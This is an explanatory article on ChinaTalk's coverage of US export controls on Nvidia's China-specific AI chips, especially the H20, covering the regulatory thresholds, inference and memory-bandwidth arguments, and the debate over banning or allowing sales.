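# ChinaTalk on Nvidia's China-specific chips and the H20 export fights

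## ChinaTalk and the chips Nvidia built for China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the dominant designer of such chips, responded to each round of restrictions with products just below the new limit, first the A800 and H800 and then the H20. The H20 caused the biggest fight. The Trump administration banned its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the ban three months later. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, has followed these chips since the first rule, and most people who discuss them on ChinaTalk favour tight controls.

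### Who speaks on ChinaTalk

Jordan Schneider, who previously worked at the Chinese video company Kwai, the hedge fund Bridgewater and the consultancy Eurasia Group, hosts the podcast and writes or co-writes much of the newsletter. When Washington changes the chip rules, Schneider tends to record an "emergency" episode within days. Schneider recorded the first of these on chip controls, ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY PODCAST*, on 9 October 2022, two days after the rule came out. The guest was Kevin Wolf, a lawyer and former official of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls.

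A small group of guests appears repeatedly. Lennart Heim studied AI and computing power at the research organisation RAND. Chris Miller wrote *Chip War*, a history of the semiconductor industry. Dylan Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips, and Chris McGuire worked on technology policy at the National Security Council. The newsletter also runs guest posts, including Venkat Somala's *Ban the H20* in March 2025.

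That title fairly reflects the show's general lean. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* of August 2025, on the decision to let H20 sales resume, Heim said flatly that "this chip should not be sold." The other guest, Miller, mostly asked questions, leaving Schneider to lay out the arguments for selling. Listeners therefore get the case for sales largely secondhand. Disagreements on the show are mostly about where to set a limit and what it should measure.

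### What the limits measure

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training means repeatedly adjusting those numbers until the model performs well, and inference means running the finished model to produce answers. Both consist mainly of multiplying and adding, and both need many chips working together. "Compute" is the computing power available for this work.

Several properties of a chip matter here, and Nvidia designed each of its China chips by reducing one of these properties and keeping the others high.

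The most obvious is arithmetic speed, or FLOPS, the number of operations the chip can perform per second. Manufacturers count these in trillions. The speed depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number, because shorter numbers are quicker to multiply. A chip that does 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers will typically do 296 trillion on 8-bit ones.

Arithmetic units, though, can only work on numbers that have reached them from memory. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory each second. To raise it, chip designers place stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right beside the processor. Heim pointed out in the August 2025 episode that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM.

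The speed of the links between chips also matters. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers spread it over many, and the chips have to exchange intermediate results constantly. A big training run uses thousands of chips, and slow links leave expensive processors idle.

### The 2022 rule, and slower links

BIS's rule of 7 October 2022 targeted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links. According to SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars*, the rule covered a chip only if its operations per second (in trillions) multiplied by the bit length reached 4,800 and its links carried 600 gigabytes per second or more.

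The rule restricted only chips that met both thresholds, so a chip could have unlimited computing power if its links stayed under 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia took its two best data-centre chips, the A100 and H100, slowed their links, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. The A800's links ran at 400 gigabytes per second, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*. SemiAnalysis judged that the modified chips performed almost identically to the originals in actual AI work, and estimated that hundreds of thousands were shipped to China.

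The link test also excluded a chip's connection to its own HBM from the start, though nobody needed that gap yet. The test covered traffic to and from other chips "other than volatile memories", a phrase that the law firm Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) reproduces, and HBM is a volatile memory.

Nvidia announced the H800 in March 2023, and the US government told the company to stop exporting it on 23 October. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants stricter controls, counts that as nearly seven months of legal sales. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in under two months on a cluster of 2,048 H800s.

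### The 2023 rule, and less arithmetic

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its fix on 17 October 2023. It dropped the link-speed test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its China chips around that parameter. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines the two measures that replaced the test.

*Total processing performance* is the old arithmetic score, stated more carefully:

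> total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length

In BIS's example, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800 (600 × 8). If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts.

*Performance density* is that score divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Only dies with modern, non-planar transistors count toward the area. Without a density test, a buyer could get around a limit on total performance by wiring together many small, efficient chips.

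For data-centre chips the rule then sets two tiers. The upper tier requires a licence, which for China BIS presumes it will deny. A chip falls into it with either

- a total of 4,800 or more, or
- a total of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.

The lower tier lets the exporter notify BIS and wait 25 days for an objection. It covers chips with either

- a total from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
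- a total of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

IFP lists the H20 at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 296 × 8 = 2,368. The 16-bit figure gives the same score (148 × 16). That is 32 points, or 1.3%, below the 2,400 threshold. With four trillion more 8-bit operations per second, the chip would have reached the threshold and needed a die larger than 1,500 square millimetres to get its density under 1.6.

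The H20's score of 2,368 is still above 1,600, so the density tests apply. Density is the score divided by the area of the logic die, so a large die with comparatively little computing power can pass. The H20 stays out of the lower tier only if its die is larger than 740 square millimetres (2,368 divided by 3.2), which is very large for a single piece of silicon. Nvidia sold the chip in China through 2024 as one these limits did not cover, so its density must be under 3.2.

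The H100 needs one correction before the same sum works. Nvidia's datasheet gives 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but with an asterisk: the figure assumes "sparsity", a trick in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. BIS counts only the ordinary, "dense" rate, which is half as high. So the H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the upper limit, and needs a licence whatever its density. (Its die would have to exceed 2,600 square millimetres to bring the density below 5.92.)

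| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second, dense | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion |
| Total processing performance | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Link speed | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |

The H20 is slower than the H100 at arithmetic by a factor of 6.7, which Heim rounds to seven. But BIS no longer tested link speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 the same 900 gigabytes per second as the H100, well above the 2022 rule's threshold of 600. Neither rule limited memory bandwidth, and Nvidia gave the H20 more of it than the H100, using six units of HBM where Heim counts five in the H100. The H20's slow arithmetic makes it poorly suited to training large models, but its memory makes it well suited to running them, and this later became the main argument for a ban.

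BIS had said it wanted to catch chips below the 2022 limits that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". The arithmetic limits served that aim reasonably well, but they did not address inference.

### How ChinaTalk received the 2023 rule

Schneider (2023) released a podcast about the new rule, *EMERGENCY POD: Export Controls Dropped!*, on 18 October, one day after the announcement. ChinaTalk posted a transcript, *New Export Controls!*, two days later under the byline Pagoda Capital News (2023). The guests were Patel, Doug O'Laughlin of the chip newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, and Jon Y, who makes the Asianometry videos. Schneider opened by saying that "recording this soon is irresponsible" and that the takes were half-baked.

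Patel explained that the 2022 rule was flawed because a company could reduce one specification of a chip and leave it excellent at everything else. Patel thought the new rule was "near perfect" at closing such gaps. It would make a "China version" of a chip very difficult to produce, and Patel doubted that one could come close to the performance of the chips sold elsewhere. O'Laughlin called the measures draconian and expected Nvidia to "figure out something clever", but thought the resulting product would be mediocre. O'Laughlin believed China's only viable option was to make its own chips.

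Three weeks later, on 9 November, Patel and two colleagues published the SemiAnalysis article *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*. One of the chips was the H20.

O'Laughlin's confidence rested on a restriction that did not exist: "The memory bandwidth restriction is really the killer." The controls covered total performance and density but did not limit memory bandwidth, which Nvidia then pushed as high as it could. Nobody in the transcript corrected the mistake, though they were reading hundreds of pages of regulation in about a day. Patel and O'Laughlin were right that any compliant chip would be far behind in raw arithmetic performance.

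Schneider recognized that Nvidia had "tiptoed right up to the line" with the H800 and would want to do so again, but expected the 25-day notice to get in the way. It would have if Nvidia had aimed for between 2,400 and 4,800, but Nvidia went below 2,400, where it didn't have to notify BIS.

Schneider's main complaint was that BIS had moved too slowly. He said it should have spotted the flaw ten months earlier and warned Nvidia not to spend engineering time on chips the government meant to block. He also pointed to a loophole in the new rule, which still let a Chinese company that could not buy the chips rent them from an American cloud provider to train a model. Patel expected some smuggling, since chips are small, but not billions of dollars' worth every quarter.

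The exchange that has held up best began when Schneider asked how far the chips needed for training differ from those needed for inference. Patel rejected the idea that worse chips are good enough for inference. Patel said that OpenAI's GPT-4 ran on H100s, something like 96 at a time, and that serving a popular product takes more chips than training the model behind it. Patel put the numbers at 20,000 processors to train GPT-4 and hundreds of thousands for Microsoft's Copilot assistant. If that is right, most of the demand for chips falls outside the purpose of a rule aimed at training. The group did not draw that conclusion and moved on to chipmaking equipment, where Patel and O'Laughlin saw much larger loopholes.

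### From the H20's launch to the end of shipments

Nvidia introduced the H20 in late 2023 and, by the account in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*, planned volume production for the following spring. IFP puts output in 2024 at a million chips or more. Officials in the Biden administration talked about banning it, Heim recalled, but ran out of time. After that the policy changed direction repeatedly:

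- **April 2025:** On the 9th, by the chronology in Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, the Trump administration blocked H20 sales with an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a named company at once and without a new public rule.
- **July 2025:** Nvidia announced on the 14th that the White House had assured it of licences to sell the H20 again.
- **August 2025:** Donald Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15% in exchange for permission to sell the chip.
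- **December 2025:** Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a more powerful chip that Nvidia had not designed for China.
- **November 2026:** Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on the 17th that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, and gave no reason, as reported in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

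## Why the H20's memory became the case for a ban

BIS wrote the October 2023 rule to slow the training of large models, so it did not restrict memory. In the March 2025 guest post *Ban the H20*, Venkat Somala argued that this focus on training was out of date. Somala had worked for the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

Somala's central claim is that running AI models has become a way of improving them. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and tend to do better the more they write. Their output can also serve as training data for the next model. Agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, run the model again at every step. Somala expected automated researchers to come next, and a lab with more inference chips could run more of them at once.

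Somala also wanted the ban imposed quickly, because every H20 sold would stay useful for years. An older chip falls behind in training within a generation, but Somala estimated that it might still deliver 60–70% of the current generation's performance in inference.

### Why generating text depends on memory

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a user sends a prompt, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. It reads each of the model's parameters (numbers set during training) from memory once and uses it for every token, so the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it can process the prompt.

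By contrast, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For each token, the chip has to read the parameters again, and it does very little arithmetic with each number before fetching the next.

The chip also has to read stored data about earlier tokens. To choose a token, the model compares its current position with every earlier token, a step known as attention. For each earlier token, it uses a "key", which determines how relevant that token is, and a "value", which holds what the token contributes. The chip stores these in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them every time. The cache grows with every token, and the chip normally reads all of it to produce the next one.

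Somala wrote that chips use about 10% of their arithmetic capacity while generating tokens, compared with 30–50% in training. *CTRL* (2026) found similar figures for H100s, whose main arithmetic units were active 10% of the time while generating answers and 56% of the time while training on those answers. The H20 has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so on average it would have enough for generating answers.

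### A worked example

Somala's memory figures are sound. The post rounds the H100's bandwidth up from Nvidia's 3.35 terabytes per second to 3.4. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, also lists the H20 with 96 GB of memory and 4.0 terabytes per second of bandwidth.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each. The chip must read 70 GB for every token, so for a single user the ceiling is

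> H20: 4,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB = 57 tokens per second
>
> H100: 3,350 GB/s ÷ 70 GB = 48 tokens per second

The H20 is 19% faster, which is simply the ratio of the two bandwidths. Somala's post says the H20 delivers 20% more peak tokens per second, with 25% less delay between tokens "at low batch sizes". (Bandwidth alone would cut the delay by 16%.)

A batch is a group of requests that the chip handles together. The chip reads the parameters once for the whole batch, so output rises with the number of requests until the arithmetic units are fully used. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, or 140 billion operations. At 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the H20 can produce at most 2,114 tokens per second across all requests. It reaches that ceiling at 37 simultaneous requests (2,114 ÷ 57). The H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second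 and reaches its ceiling at about 295 requests. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) also puts the H100's limit near 295, using 16-bit numbers.

| Simultaneous requests | H20, tokens per second | H100, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
| 37 | 2,114 | 1,771 |
| 100 | 2,114 | 4,786 |
| 295 | 2,114 | 14,118 |

The H100 overtakes the H20 at a batch size of about 45 requests and ends up nearly seven times faster. These speeds are upper limits that ignore the cache, but they show how much the "20% faster" figure depends on batch size. The figure also predates the debate. Patel and colleagues wrote in November 2023, before mass production had begun, that one of the new chips was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. In April 2025, IFP cited them when it claimed that the H20 is 20% faster at inference, but it didn't mention the batch size.

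### The cache, and how DeepSeek shrank it

Adding the cache back helps the H20. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model of about the size in the example, needs 327 kilobytes of cache per token, according to Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*. A conversation of 8,000 tokens then has a cache of 2.6 GB. Once the 70 GB of parameters are loaded, an H20 has room for nine such conversations and an H100 for three. (Operators usually spread a model over several chips. With eight, the H20's lead in spare memory falls to about 22%.)

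The chip can read the model's parameters once for several requests, but it has to read each request's cache separately. The H20 can read a 2.6 GB cache about 1,500 times a second, enough to produce about 1,500 tokens, while its arithmetic units could handle 2,114. At that context length, memory bandwidth is the limit for any number of users, and the H20 keeps its 19% lead. For a model of this kind, Somala was right that long contexts favour the chip.

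DeepSeek's models work differently. Attention runs many comparisons in parallel, in units called heads. In most models, each small group of heads has its own keys and values, but DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, stores one compressed record per token that all the heads share. Zhao and colleagues report that this takes 70 kilobytes per token, 79% less than Qwen's model uses. The chip therefore reads less data, but every head has to do its own arithmetic on the shared record.

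That trade suits an H100 better than an H20. Meng and Pan (2026) calculate in *GQLA* that DeepSeek's attention needs about 242 operations for each byte read. The H800, which has the H100's arithmetic and bandwidth, can do 295 operations in the time it takes to read a byte. The H20-3e, a later H20 with faster memory, can do 31, so its arithmetic limits its speed and most of its bandwidth goes unused. *AMLA* (2025) likewise describes the method as well suited to the H800 and to Huawei's Ascend 910.

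*Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), by the Chinese AI company StepFun, estimates the difference in cost, assuming ideal conditions and rents of $2 an hour for an H800 and $0.80 for an H20. At 8,000 tokens of context, the attention step for a million tokens of DeepSeek-V3 output costs 5.4 cents on the H800 and 12.8 cents on the H20. For the larger Qwen3 model, which uses ordinary attention, the H20 is cheaper, at 5.4 cents compared with 13.5 cents on the H800.

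Somala saw part of this, writing that DeepSeek's method makes short and medium tasks depend more on arithmetic and widens the lead of cutting-edge chips, but applied the point to older chips and not to the H20. Somala also thought very long contexts would remain limited by memory. That generally doesn't hold on an H20, because a longer context increases the arithmetic and the reading in the same proportion. The exception is when engineers split the heads across eight chips. Each chip still reads the whole shared record, so memory becomes the limit again.

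Measured speeds support this, though the set-ups differ. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports 5,700 output tokens per second from each H20 server running DeepSeek-R1 at Ant Group, with prompts of 4,096 tokens. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second from each H100 server, with prompts of 2,000 tokens.

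Chinese companies bought H20s to run DeepSeek anyway. A report translated in ChinAI's *Computing Power Shifts in the AI Inference Era* put the H20's performance at a tenth of the H100's, called it "more than enough for inference", and said Tencent had ordered 100,000 to 200,000. Engineers can also adapt a model to the chip. Meng and Pan modified DeepSeek-V3.1 to make more use of the H20-3e's memory, which raised output by 22–35%. The modified model's average test score barely changed, but it became noticeably worse at predicting text. Chinese buyers could not legally import the H100, so the H20 only had to beat the other chips they could get, and its performance against the H100 matters less than Somala's post implies.

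### Thirty times the efficiency, a fifteenth of the hardware

The weakest step in *Ban the H20* is its calculation of how much inference China could run under export controls. Somala wrote that if the controls left China with a fifteenth of America's hardware, a 30-fold advantage in efficiency would still let it run nearly twice as much inference as America. The 30-fold figure is close to the post's comparison of running costs, in which DeepSeek's R1 is about 27 times cheaper than OpenAI's o1.

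That comparison is between two products, so if it uses the companies' prices, it includes OpenAI's profit margin. Even if the whole gap is technical, the calculation holds only if American labs keep running their models the old way, and DeepSeek had published its methods. Zhao and colleagues describe the compressed cache, the 8-bit arithmetic and the design that activates only a fraction of the model for each token. By May 2025, two months after Somala's post, LMSYS had an open-source system on 96 H100s that nearly matched the speeds DeepSeek reported. Once both countries use the same methods, the efficiency gain cancels out and the 15-fold gap in hardware remains.

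A reader commenting on the post asked whether Western firms could copy the gains. Somala partly answers this in the text by suggesting that Chinese labs might keep future breakthroughs to themselves, but American labs can do that too. The case for a ban is stronger without this step anyway, because if efficiency could outweigh hardware 30 to 15, cutting the hardware would achieve less.

### Heim on the "obsolete" chip

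In August 2025 Trump defended the resumption of sales by calling the H20 "obsolete" and saying China already had it in another form. Lennart Heim responded on ChinaTalk the same week and largely agreed about the chip's computing speed. He said the H20 was about 14 times slower than the Blackwell chips that followed the H100, and was not a great chip for training.

Heim disagreed about memory. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 3.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, compared with the H20's four, and it uses high-bandwidth memory that China could no longer legally buy. Heim thought the H20 had become more important since its launch, because reasoning models generate far more tokens and labs use some of those tokens to train the next generation. Heim's argument is the same as Somala's, but stronger because it leaves out the claim about efficiency.

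Heim also mentioned rumours of an "H20E" with newer memory, which he expected to reach five terabytes per second or more. The H20-3e that Meng and Pan used reaches 4.8 terabytes per second, with the same arithmetic speed as the original. In LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), a server of H20s with 141 GB of memory each generated 271 tokens per second for a single user. The figure reported for the B300, Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chip, was 384. A difference of only 1.4 times, three years after the H20's design, is hard to reconcile with calling the chip "obsolete", though the H20 compares best when serving one user at a time.

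### How much of AI's computing is inference

There are few estimates for the industry as a whole. IFP cites a February 2024 estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that inference made up 40% of the use of Nvidia's chips, up from 10% six or seven years earlier. It also cites analysts who forecast that inference would use 4.5 times as much compute as training by 2026.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, which is inference. Software then scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model toward the better ones. Gao and colleagues describe a run on more than 3,000 chips in which Alibaba assigned five chips to generating attempts for every one that did the training. Even then, the training chips spent up to 62% of an iteration waiting for data. Five in six chips were doing inference in order to train a model, so a rule that restricts training chips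 but allows inference chips no longer separates the two activities.

Whether the H20 is the right chip for that work depends on the task. Gao and colleagues compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same. On maths problems with few turns and long answers, the H20s took 49–79% of the H800s' time. On a game with many turns, the H800s were faster, taking as little as 53% of the H20s' time, because the model has to read new observations at every turn and reading is the part of the job that depends on arithmetic.

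This counts against one of Somala's three trends. Agents use a lot of inference, but those that take many short turns use the kind the H20 is bad at. In a larger test on a mix of agent tasks, 208 H20s did worse than 72 H800s at about equal cost. A combination of 64 H800s and 24 H20s beat both, with the H20s handling the maths and games. A Chinese lab that already owns H800s can therefore benefit from adding H20s, even where replacing its H800s with them would make performance worse.

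### The Institute for Progress analysis

IFP published a case against the H20 in April 2025, a few weeks after Somala's. It makes the same argument about inference and adds that many of the sales were probably already illegal. US rules bar the export of such chips to China for use in a "supercomputer", defined as a system that performs 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s reach that threshold, based on the chip's speed in a shortened 32-bit format. At its full 32-bit speed, the number is about 4,500. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, which they would have had to split among nearly 500 separate clusters to stay legal by IFP's count.

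The size of the orders is good evidence, but IFP's other evidence is weaker. Tencent's published code mentions H20s in connection with its Hunyuan-Large model, and IFP calculated that training the model on a cluster within the legal limit would have taken four to nine months. DeepSeek had trained a model of similar size in under two, so IFP inferred that Tencent's cluster was probably over the limit. But the code covers only fine-tuning, a short final stage of training, and DeepSeek's training time is a poor guide to Tencent's.

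This legal argument concerns only the H20's arithmetic capacity, not its memory. Each chip is slow, but large numbers of them provide substantial capacity. About 13,700 H20s match the raw arithmetic capacity of the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3, and the pending orders were for nearly a hundred times as many H20s.

For the longer term, IFP proposed two versions of a rule on memory. BIS already restricted high-bandwidth memory sold on its own, but not memory attached to a processor. It could extend the restriction to data-centre chips that come with such memory, which would let it reuse existing definitions. Or it could add memory bandwidth to the measures in the 2023 rule, with a threshold it could adjust over time. IFP later used the H200 to show how much memory matters. The H200 has the same logic die as the H100, but it runs models better because it has six stacks of more advanced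 memory instead of five. Either version of the rule would have covered the H20-3e, whose extra bandwidth did not count toward the limits on arithmetic performance.

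## Chip supply as a chokepoint, and the case for selling

How much the H20 matters to China depends on how many comparable chips China can make itself. Lennart Heim thought quantity was "way more important" than the chip's quality. In ChinaTalk's August 2025 episode, he said that selling a few thousand H20s would be very different from selling the million that forecasters expected.

### What a million H20s would add

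Heim's figure for Huawei's output came from US officials. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025. (The transcript gives Kessler's name as "Tesla".) A million H20s would be five times that number, but the H20 and the Ascend have different strengths.

The H20 has a quarter more memory bandwidth than the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time, but the 910C does arithmetic much faster. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* in October 2025 that the 910C is slightly below an H100 on paper. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed.

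The official figure of 200,000 for Huawei's output is also in dispute. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis article, called it "significantly off the mark" and estimated 805,000 Ascends for 2025. Of those, 653,000 were 910Cs and most of the rest were 910Bs, each of which is half a 910C. The table compares the totals, assuming that a 910C has 75–100% of an H100's arithmetic speed.

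| | 1 million H20s | 200,000 Ascend 910Cs | 805,000 Ascends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth, million TB/s | 4.0 | 0.64 | 2.3 |
| Arithmetic, in H100s | 150,000 | 150,000–200,000 | 550,000–730,000 |

By the official figure for Huawei's total output, a million H20s would provide six times as much memory bandwidth as Huawei's chips but no more arithmetic capacity. "Five times more" is therefore about right for generating text but badly wrong for training. By SemiAnalysis's figure, the H20s would provide 1.7 times the bandwidth and at most about a quarter of the arithmetic capacity.

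Heim's ratio fits the SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026 better. Huawei's 2025 output relied on stockpiles, including 2.9 million Ascend dies made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, in violation of export controls. It also used imported high-bandwidth memory, which Patel and colleagues expected to run out by the end of 2025. They forecast that Huawei would make 250,000–300,000 910Cs in 2026 with Chinese memory alone.

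### McGuire's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia

McGuire compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans. In October 2025, Nvidia's best chip was about four times as powerful as Huawei's. The chip Nvidia planned for the third quarter of 2027 would be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's 2027 chip. McGuire estimated that Huawei would need to make about 200 million chips in 2027 to match the computing power of Nvidia's seven to eight million. That would take 11 million silicon wafers, and TSMC makes about 17 million a year in total. McGuire assumed that both companies would make only their best chips, and admitted that this was probably inaccurate.

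Some of the other numbers were less precise. McGuire said America was approaching "50 times more chips" than China, but the figures behind the claim, five million Nvidia chips a year and a press report of 600,000 Ascends in 2026, give a ratio of about eight to one. Fifty makes sense only as a ratio of computing power, and it is too low for that, because McGuire expected each Nvidia chip to be perhaps ten times better, which would make the ratio about 80. Even with SemiAnalysis's figure of 805,000 Ascends in 2025, and four times the computing power per Nvidia chip, Nvidia would be about 25 times ahead.

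McGuire had expected no Chinese chip as good as the H100 until the fourth quarter of 2027. Huawei now plans to release the training version of its Ascend 960 in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026). The earlier launch does not necessarily mean more chips, because Huawei admitted at the September 2026 conference where it announced the plan that supply could not keep up with demand, as Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

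### Would sales starve Huawei of customers?

Advocates of selling argue that money spent on Nvidia chips doesn't go to Huawei or SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Chris Miller argued that an executive told to build a good data centre for Alibaba will want the best chips available. If those are Nvidia's, the executive may buy a few of Huawei's Ascend chips to please Beijing and leave them in a closet. A ban removes that choice, he argued, so private companies that had no wish to help Huawei end up paying for its development.

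Heim thought those companies were buying Ascends anyway, because they had learned from Washington's reversals that it could cut them off at any time. SMIC would also keep improving without AI orders, since smartphone chips drive much of its progress. Heim compared Nvidia with Intel, which can still sell processors in China but is losing market share as the Chinese government tells its offices to buy domestic ones.

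McGuire's reply is stronger. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, H20 sales don't take customers from it. Beijing can reserve enough of the market for domestic chips and let Nvidia supply the rest. Huawei's admission of a shortage in 2026 supports this argument, though it holds only while the shortage lasts.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, often said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. Schneider pointed out that Nvidia had never published the underlying numbers, and that Huawei's share could rise simply because the market had shrunk. The same caution applies to a claim Huawei's Eric Xu made in autumn 2026, reported in ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s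 had entered mainland China under the licences available since December 2025, so Huawei did not need to sell many chips to exceed that number.

### Keeping Chinese developers on CUDA

Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and moving to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. Patel and colleagues reported, for example, that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, talked of getting China "addicted" to American technology.

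Heim called this a one-time cost, which Google had already incurred when it moved to its own chips. He also saw no political benefit in the dependence, because a chip's owner can run anything on it. "It's not like if you use CUDA, your systems are more aligned," he said.

Anton Leicht makes a better version of the argument in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, and Heim's reply doesn't fully answer it. Leicht, who leaves open whether the exports are a good idea, accepts that China will eventually make plenty of chips, but argues that Washington can influence how well Chinese software works with them by then. While Chinese labs use Nvidia's chips, they put less work into adapting their models to Huawei's. On this view, America benefits if the labs have to do that work later, even if they only have to do it once.

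Heim conceded that Huawei's software gets worse when fewer people use it. But he thought AI could be "a really big deal" within three or four years, and then the computing power China gains now would outweigh any delay to its software. Leicht thought current uses of AI were "not all that valuable", so he was willing to let China gain computing power in order to delay its software. They disagreed mostly about how soon AI will matter, and neither had much evidence for his view of the timing.

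### Taiwan

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that selling chips to China reduces the risk of war. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. If China can buy them, a war that destroyed TSMC's factories would hurt China as well as America, so China has more to lose than if it were cut off. Thompson accused supporters of the controls of treating other countries as "mere props" that would not react.

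Schneider thought access to AI chips would be "about the 12th thing" on a Chinese leader's mind when deciding whether to invade Taiwan. Politics in Beijing and Taipei, the reliability of China's army, and the willingness of America and Japan to fight would all matter more. He added that China has often caught up in an industry under adverse conditions, so it could respond to a chip ban in ways other than invasion. Heim accepted Thompson's argument only "on the margin".

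Miller's objection, the most concrete, was that China would still lose a great deal if TSMC's factories were destroyed. Most of the advanced chips China gets from Taiwan are for phones and computers, which the controls largely don't restrict. Miller also doubted that Xi Jinping sees AI as decisive, since SMIC was still using its best production lines to make smartphone chips.

Schneider's own position is less consistent. He suggested that a large American lead in chips might deter an invasion by convincing Beijing that it would lose. AI chips can't have that much effect on the decision to invade and also be twelfth on the list.

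### Does China already have enough compute?

In April 2026 Huang debated the controls with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel). Dwarkesh Patel was worried about cyberattacks. He argued that a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand, so the number of chips available for inference matters. Huang answered that China has "plenty of compute already" and had passed the threshold for such attacks. If a dangerous capability needs only a fixed amount of compute, and China has it, further sales don't increase that danger. To address the risk, Huang proposed dialogue with China and its researchers.

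Schneider replied in ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* that more compute never stops being useful to military users. Chinese labs also need compute to invent more efficient methods. On dialogue, Schneider recalled that Barack Obama and Xi had reached a hacking truce that lasted "maybe three months". Huang may be right about a single attack, but Dwarkesh Patel had asked about many at once. But Schneider doubted that an advantage in cyberattacks would last long, because defenders can isolate their networks.

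China has more compute than its own factories and legal imports would suggest, and much of it is Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis said in November 2026 that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts that into as many as 1.5 million chips. Even 500,000 chips no faster than H100s could do as much arithmetic as more than three million H20s. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, found at least $11 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in public trade statistics for 2026 alone. Those statistics mix AI servers with ordinary ones, so the AI share was inferred from unusually high prices.

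Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together make up almost half of China's AI compute. That gives some support to Huang's "plenty", but it also means Chinese companies went to great trouble and expense to get more.

In *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, a summer 2026 interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Schneider said that by ChinaTalk's calculations, the rest of the world had 10 to 13 times as much compute overall as China. He expected that ratio to last five years. McGuire estimated a much larger and widening gap, probably in part because Schneider counted the computing power China gets through the cloud.

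Over the same period, the gap between the best American and Chinese models had narrowed to about six months, by Schneider's estimate, despite America's advantage in compute. He argued that this advantage would matter more for how much AI each country can use.

### The risk of provoking Beijing

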